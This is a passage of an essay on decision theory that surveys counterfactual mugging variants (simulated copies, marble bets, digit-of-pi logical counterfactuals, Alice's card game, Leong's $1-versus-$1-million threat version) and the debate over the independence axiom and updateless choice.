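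How Omega makes its prediction also matters, and neither Nesov nor Leong specified it. In an older LessWrong discussion, someone imagined that Omega predicts without creating a conscious copy, but your penniless friend Bill simulates you being asked for money whenever you would otherwise not be asked. When you are asked, you might be Bill's copy, but paying Bill has no effect on Omega. With $100 at stake, paying loses you $50 on average. Cooper and colleagues suggest that you should perhaps identify with a prediction even if nobody runs a simulation, because something certain to act exactly as you do may deserve to count as a copy. Someone who refuses to pay and thinks a prediction on paper isn't a person has little reason to agree.

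Running more than one simulation creates a further problem. The commenter who invented Bill also supposed that Omega asks for $101 on tails, pays only $100 on heads, and runs two simulations. You might then give yourself a two-thirds chance of being simulated and pay, since two thirds of $100 is more than a third of $101. But if you paid every time, you would lose an average of 50 cents a round. The reasoning wrongly credits each copy with the whole prize. If Omega follows one of the two copies at random, each copy's payment is worth only $50, and two thirds of $50 is slightly less than a third of $101, so you refuse.

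Cooper and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a causal theorist can always accept the policy that looks best beforehand, though she may be able to accept others too. One condition is that predictions change smoothly with the agent's probability of choosing each action. If they jump suddenly, then in some cases no reasonable belief about whether she is a copy will reliably lead her to the best policy.

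The simulation argument works only if some copy of you exists in the other branch and hears what you hear. The LessWrong contributor who suggested that identical versions would care about each other illustrates this by relating counterfactual mugging to a puzzle by the user Psy-Kosh. Ten copies of you share a bank account. Omega gives green marbles to nine of them if a coin lands tails, and to one if it lands heads. Omega then offers the holders a single bet that costs the account $1 on tails and earns it $5 on heads. Before the toss, the bet is worth $2 on average. But a copy with a green marble thinks tails is 90% likely, values the bet at 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −$0.40, and declines.

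Like the player with two simulations, she mistakenly charges herself the whole dollar on tails, when nine copies hold marbles. If Omega lets one holder, picked at random, answer for everyone, her answer costs the account a ninth of a dollar on average when the coin lands tails. The bet is then worth 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1/9 = $0.40 to her, and she accepts it while remaining updateful. Now suppose that all ten copies get a marble on tails and none do on heads, where Omega pays the $5 if it predicts that a holder would have accepted. Before the toss, the bet is still worth $2. But a copy with a marble now knows that the coin landed tails and that accepting can only cost the account money, so the updateful agent refuses. This is counterfactual mugging with an Omega that predicts without simulating anyone.

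## What do the versions with a digit of pi and with a threat add?

On 16 September 2020, Leong published a version of his game that replaces the coin with the 10,000th digit of pi. Most people would say that a coin that landed heads could have landed tails, but whether the digit is odd or even could never have been different, so the other branch is logically impossible. In 2026 he went back to the coin and changed the payoffs instead, so that Omega threatens you with $1 million of damage.

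### A digit of pi instead of a coin

Omega tells you whether a certain digit of pi is odd or even and asks you for $100. It gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had it told you the opposite. The game assumes that you don't have a computer with you, because a computer could find the digit in a moment.

Leong at first thought that no version with a digit of pi could exist. Suppose the digit is even. To say what you would do if it were odd, you seem to need a world in which it is odd, and there isn't one. Assuming that the digit is odd gives a contradiction, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so you could prove both that you would pay and that you would refuse.

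He had discussed this difficulty earlier, in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, using Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver who predicts perfectly leaves non-payers behind, so it makes no sense to ask what a non-payer would do on reaching town. If the driver ignores the prediction and picks up everyone one time in 10,000, a few non-payers reach town and the question makes sense. A similar change can't help with the digit of pi, because no rate of prediction error can make an even digit odd.

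Leong's solution is to have Omega predict your response to a message. If an agent is a program that receives a message and returns an action, it will return something when it receives "The digit is odd", even if that message is false. Omega only has to predict that output. *A Short Note on UDT* (updateless decision theory) uses the same idea to let predictors deal with inconsistent situations.

Leong then argued that the coin should be treated the same way. If the universe is deterministic, the coin could only have landed the way it did. You lack information about the coin, and could describe both a heads world and a tails world that fit everything you know, whereas with the digit you lack computing power, and only one of the two descriptions is consistent. But Omega makes its prediction in the same way in both games, and in the digit game too, always paying earns $9,900 and never paying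 earns nothing. Leong concluded that you should pay, and that you should therefore also pay in a one-sided mugging that uses the digit.

That last step is no stronger than it was with a coin, as Demski pointed out in reply.

The digit also creates a problem that the coin does not. Suppose again that it is even. Someone who refuses on "even" and pays on "odd" is then certain to get $10,000, because Omega will truthfully tell her "even" and predict that she would have paid on "odd". With a fair coin, such a policy wins the prize only half the time. An agent who could calculate the digit would do best to check Omega's message and pay only if it was false, since she would collect the prize every time and never pay. Always paying is therefore the best policy only if she ranks the policies as if she didn't know the digit.

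### Alice's cards in place of Omega

Demski suggested changing the example to avoid impossible situations. In the card game from *Embedded Agency*, Alice hides a low card, at a cost of 25 cents, so that Bob can't infer that a hidden card must be high. Bob takes Omega's role. He sits in the next room and can't see her face, so he has to rely on knowing how she plays. We can compare Alice's strategies as game theorists routinely do, without explaining how Bob imagines an impossible world. If her strategy is to show low cards, Bob can tell when she has a high one.

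To bring mathematics into the game, Demski had a pseudorandom number generator deal the card. The generator follows fixed rules, so its output is as settled as a digit of pi, but neither player can work it out. Alice's best strategy is still never to show her card. Leong answered that Alice plays only once and has no reason to hide a low card unless she thinks Bob is a powerful predictor. The game therefore still depends on a good predictor, though of a more familiar kind.

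The card game reproduces counterfactual mugging, but Demski wasn't sure that anyone could devise a similar one for Leong's two-sided game. One obstacle is that once Alice shows a card, Bob knows what it is, whatever she would have done with the other one. If he reacts only to what he believes about the card, her loss after showing it can't depend on the other branch. In Leong's game, the payoff does depend on the other branch, since someone who refuses gets $10,000 if she would have paid there and nothing if she wouldn't.

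### How much mathematics should she ignore?

With a coin, an updateless agent can rank policies by what she knew before she heard the result. She can't do the same with a digit of pi, because the digit follows from the definition of pi, which she may have known since school. She would have to rank policies by what she knew before she had done some of her thinking, and decide how much of that thinking to disregard.

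In the discussion under *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski said that the agent should ignore enough of what she knows to give Omega the money, but not so much that she no longer understands the problem. He saw no clear line between the two. In his example, a counterfactual mugging depends on whether a large number is prime, and it is unclear how many of the usual shortcuts for spotting primes the agent may use.

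Her answer can decide whether she pays. Suppose the number has 100 digits and isn't prime. Omega asks for $100, and would have paid her $10,000 if the number had been prime.

| What she takes into account | Chance that the number is prime | Average gain from paying |
|---|---|---|
| It has 100 digits | about 1 in 230 | −$56 |
| It is also odd | about 1 in 115 | −$12 |
| It is also not a multiple of 3 | about 1 in 77 | +$31 |
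| Everything, including that it isn't prime | 0 | −$100 |

She refuses in the first two rows, pays in the third and refuses in the fourth, and each row adds only facts that she could have worked out for herself. One LessWrong contributor suggests that she ignore observations but keep the results of her own calculations. It is unclear how to apply that rule when Omega tells her a digit of pi, because she then learns a mathematical fact by observation.

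How Omega chose the question also matters. The same discussion includes an Omega that offers a prize if the second prime number is 4. Paying this Omega is a bad policy if it looks for false statements, but could do well on average if its method is equally likely to pick true ones.

One participant tried to formalize the mugging as a program. The agent looks for short proofs about the results of its choices, the predictor looks for longer ones, and proving the value of the mathematical coin takes a still longer proof. The agent pays, but only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. It doesn't know how hard the coin is, so it can't rule out that the predictor will prove the coin's value. In the branch with the prize, the predictor would then know that the agent is never asked for money. The statement "if the agent is asked, it pays" would be trivially true, so the predictor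 would reward agents that refuse too.

Demski thought an agent might guess from experience, without proof, that a calculation is hard. It could then think briefly, choose a policy and stick to it. But if it stops thinking too early, its beliefs may be poor, and if it thinks too long, it may discover the answer it was supposed to ignore.

Leong's two-sided game avoids part of this problem. Always paying beats never paying by $9,900 whatever the odds, so an agent choosing between the two needn't decide how much of her knowledge about the digit to ignore. She has to decide only if she also considers paying in just one of the two cases, which can do better than always paying once she is nearly certain of the digit.

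### One dollar or a million

By 2026 Leong thought his original game, a symmetric counterfactual mugging, had explained less than he had hoped. In *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner’s Dilemma* he cut the price to $1 and replaced the prize with a threat.

1. Omega tosses a coin.
2. Omega predicts what you would have chosen on the other result, writes the prediction down and seals it in an envelope.
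3. Omega tells you how the coin landed and explains the whole game, including what is still to come.
4. Omega asks you to decide whether to pay $1.
5. You decide.
6. Omega opens the envelope. If the paper says that you would have refused, Omega does $1 million of damage to you.

These are your payoffs in the branch that really happened:

| | You would have paid in the other branch | You would have refused in the other branch |
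|---|---|---|
| You pay | −$1 | −$1,000,001 |
| You refuse | $0 | −$1,000,000 |

Refusing saves you $1 in either column. But if you always pay, you lose $1 however the coin lands, and if you never pay, you lose $1 million. Adding $1 million to every entry would turn the threat into a prize and produce the original game with different amounts. The threatened loss is a million times the payment, while the original prize was a hundred times the payment.

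This makes the game less dependent on perfect prediction. If Omega is right with probability q, always paying has the higher average payoff whenever q is above 0.5000005, compared with 0.505 in the original. Leong's own answer to people who doubt that perfect predictors are possible was that a decision theory that fails against one probably has deeper problems.

### Garrabrant's complaint about expected utility

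Leong meant the new version as an argument against consequentialism, which in decision theory is the rule that your choice should depend only on what is still possible (not the ethical doctrine of the same name). An agent who follows this rule chooses updatefully. Leong compares refusing to pay with pressing a button that saves you a trivial sum but destroys a great deal of value in the other branch. If you don't care about the other branch, you press the button. The version of you in that branch presses it too, so you lose the million.

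He got the idea from Kendiukhov's essay *On The Independence Axiom*, which quotes a 2022 comment by Scott Garrabrant, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Demski. Garrabrant called expected utility maximisation a mistake. He said that every argument for it he knew of assumed that once you observe something, you stop caring about the worlds where you observed something else.

Under the independence axiom, if you prefer gamble A to gamble B, you should also prefer some chance of A, with C otherwise, to the same chance of B, with C otherwise, whatever C is. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone who obeys this axiom and three others chooses as if maximising expected utility.

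Kendiukhov thinks the best argument for the axiom is a result Peter Hammond published in 1988. Hammond showed that if you always carry out your plans and are a consequentialist, you must obey independence. People often defend the axiom by arguing that anyone who breaks it will pay for a series of trades that leads back to where they started. Kendiukhov replies that carrying out your plans is enough to prevent this, so you can give up consequentialism instead of accepting the axiom. Edward McClennen called this resolute choice, which means picking the best plan for the whole tree of possibilities and sticking to it. Someone who pays Omega $1 because she would have planned to is choosing resolutely. A "sophisticated" chooser instead predicts her later choices and plans around them. If she is a causal theorist, she can foresee before the toss that she will refuse to pay however the coin lands,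 but she still misses out on the million.

One commenter on the essay objected that resolute choosers must either act against their preferences when the moment comes or change those preferences. Another said that anyone who gives up consequentialism forgoes money they could have had. Leong's game is a good reply to the second commenter, because the payer forgoes only $1, while a consequentialist who treats her two choices as separate takes the $1 and loses $1 million.

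Leong also offered the game in the comments as a challenge to the independence axiom. Kendiukhov answered that it mainly challenges causal decision theory and is closer to Newcomb's problem. I think Kendiukhov is right. Always paying loses $1 for certain and never paying loses $1 million for certain, so an expected utility maximiser who ranks policies will pay without breaking any axiom. The axiom seems to fail only if you treat paying and refusing as gambles A and B and the other branch as C, but C is not the same in both gambles, because what happens in the other branch depends on whether you are someone who pays. Another commenter made the general point that an updateless agent still obeys independence when it chooses among policies.

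Garrabrant's complaint still holds, because it is about the reasons for accepting the axiom. An updateless agent may happen to obey the axiom, but an argument that assumes she forgets the other branches gives her no reason to.

### What readers objected to

One reader of the 2026 post refused to pay because the other version of him didn't exist. He argued that Omega could punish him only through someone unreal, so it would never punish anyone. Leong had invited this reply by saying that your refusal does damage only in the branch you know to be unreal, though to someone in that branch, yours is the unreal one. A better answer, also raised in the discussion, is that Omega's prediction and the envelope exist in the real branch even though the reader's other self doesn't, and the reader had just announced what the prediction would be. The reader then said he was no longer sure who knew what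 and when, and Leong, who had been editing the wording as he went, admitted that this had probably made it more confusing.

Another reader pointed out that Leong had turned a bribe into extortion. The reader attributed to Yudkowsky the view that you should accept bribes, because that encourages more offers, and refuse extortion, because giving in encourages more threats. Leong called this a good point and added the assumptions that nobody will ever find out, that you can't discourage Omega, and that it will never do anything like this again. These assumptions deal with the objection, but the original game didn't need them. Someone who refuses threats on principle could accept Leong's whole argument about policies and still hesitate over the new version.

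A third reader asked why the game should change the minds of causal theorists, who already know they lose to predictors. The only person who responded asked which choice in counterfactual mugging the reader meant by "biting the bullet". Raising the stakes does not weaken the causal theorists' usual reply to Newcomb's problem, which works just as well for a sealed envelope.

The new amounts also make it easier for an updateful evidential agent to pay, because the gap she needs between her two estimates falls from 1 percentage point to one in a million. To make more evidential agents refuse, Omega would have to raise the price towards the cost of the damage, but Leong lowered it to $1.
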